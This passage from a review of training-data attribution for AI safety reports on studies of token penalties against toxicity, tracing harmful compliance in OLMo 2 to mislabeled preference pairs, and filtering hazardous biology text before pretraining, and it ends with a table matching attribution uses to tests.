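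They then changed both the scores and the intervention. The new score subtracts an example's influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones, and it applies to single tokens rather than whole documents. They selected about 2 percent of the tokens, a set $T$, and kept them in the data with their effect reversed:

$$L=-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_j)+\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_j),$$

where $p(x_j)$ is the probability that the model gives token $j$ after the preceding ones. Removing a token lowers its weight in the loss from 1 to 0, while this penalty lowers it to −1. In a linear estimate, the penalty has twice the effect of removal.

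The table gives results for Pythia-1B, a larger model. A prompt counts as toxic if at least one of 25 completions is toxic. The last column shows accuracy at predicting the final word of a passage.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Remove text with banned words | 44.8% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Remove text that a classifier rates toxic | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
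| Fine-tune on human preferences | 43.3% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| Steer each word choice with a second model | 13.8% | Not reported | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity the most, with some loss of fluency. Coalson and colleagues used the same toxicity classifier to choose the queries and judge the results, which could have favored their method, but toxicity also fell from 56.3 to 23.0 percent when measured with a separate classifier for subtler toxicity. When they applied the penalty by fine-tuning existing models, toxicity fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3 with almost no loss of fluency.

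The penalty's success doesn't show that the selected tokens caused the toxicity, because training a model against toxic text should make it less toxic regardless of where it learned the behavior. When Coalson and colleagues tested removal, influence did worse than the classifier, which reduced the share of toxic prompts on Pythia-160M by 46 percent. They also changed the scores and the intervention together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

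Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, examined a fault that nobody had planted. After preference training, OLMo 2 complied with some harmful requests that it had refused before. An automatic grader had chosen the better response in each of the 378,341 pairs in the training data, and in some pairs it had chosen a harmful answer over a refusal.

Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs by a direction in the model's activations, as Kowal and colleagues did for traits such as "evil". They then repeated the preference training from the checkpoint before it, with the top 30,000 pairs either removed or changed by swapping the preferred and rejected responses. Removing the pairs reduced the rate of harmful responses from between 7 and 8 percent to 2.9 percent, and swapping the responses reduced it to 1.7 percent. Both results were better than those from rankings by gradient similarity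 or by a language model judge. Ranking all the pairs cost about \$30 in computing, compared with \$320 for gradients and \$500 for the judge.

Removal gives better evidence about the cause than swapping, because swapping also adds as many as 30,000 examples that teach the opposite behavior. A developer who only wants a safer model may prefer swapping, but should check that the model hasn't started refusing harmless requests.

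Outside researchers could run this test because the developer of OLMo 2 publishes its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. For most commercial models, only the developer could do it.

### Removing hazardous knowledge before training

A developer may also want to keep certain knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text on hazardous biology topics before training would do this. This is a large leave-group-out experiment, and it needs no attribution scores because a filter defines the group by subject.

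They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. A second version used a classifier in the final stage to restore documents the list had caught by mistake, so it removed only 5.0 percent there. They repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered models got the same amount of training as the unfiltered ones.

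To measure behavior, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest answer got 46 percent of them right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options.

On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge showed no clear decline. They also resisted relearning the material during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. Their resistance was over ten times greater than that of models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text undid some of those safeguards but didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

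This resistance is itself a behavior measure, and it matters when anyone can download and modify a model. Two models may answer equally poorly today even though one would relearn the subject quickly. A developer therefore can't use a local response in the present answers to determine which model is safer to release.

The experiment measures the effect of a broad group of documents. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, so the results don't show which documents mattered or whether a narrower filter would have worked as well. The questions test knowledge of facts rather than the ability to cause harm, and the filtered models could still use information in the prompt. Adding documents with deliberately false content gave no clear improvement over filtering.

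Removal worked much better here than in the toxicity experiment. One likely reason is that specialist facts appear in a limited set of documents with a recognizable vocabulary, so a broad filter can remove nearly all of those documents. Toxic language is spread across ordinary web text, so a model can still learn it from the text that remains after filtering.

By August 2025, several leading developers had said that they filtered hazardous material from their pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they evaluated the result.

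### Matching uses to questions

Compensation and safety each take two rows, because different versions of the decision need different counterfactuals.

| Use | Behavior measure | Intervention | Training process | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | The fault, on inputs where it occurs | Remove or correct suspected examples | Local response to rank suspects, then retraining | Fault gone after the fix, wanted behavior intact |
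| Unlearning | All outputs, as distributions over models | Remove the whole forget set | Retraining from scratch | Unlearned models match retrained ones |
| Payment by causal share | Log-probability of what customers buy | Add each owner's data to groups of other owners | Retraining on each combination | Shares stable across training runs and when owners copy or split data |
| Payment by licensed use | None | None | None | Records of what the developer used |
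| Safety: unwanted behavior | Rate of the behavior in sampled responses | Remove or relabel the suspected data | Retraining from the stage that used the data | Larger drop than from other selections of equal size |
| Safety: hazardous knowledge | Test accuracy, before and after further training | Remove all text on the subject | Retraining from scratch | Knowledge absent and slow to return, general ability intact |
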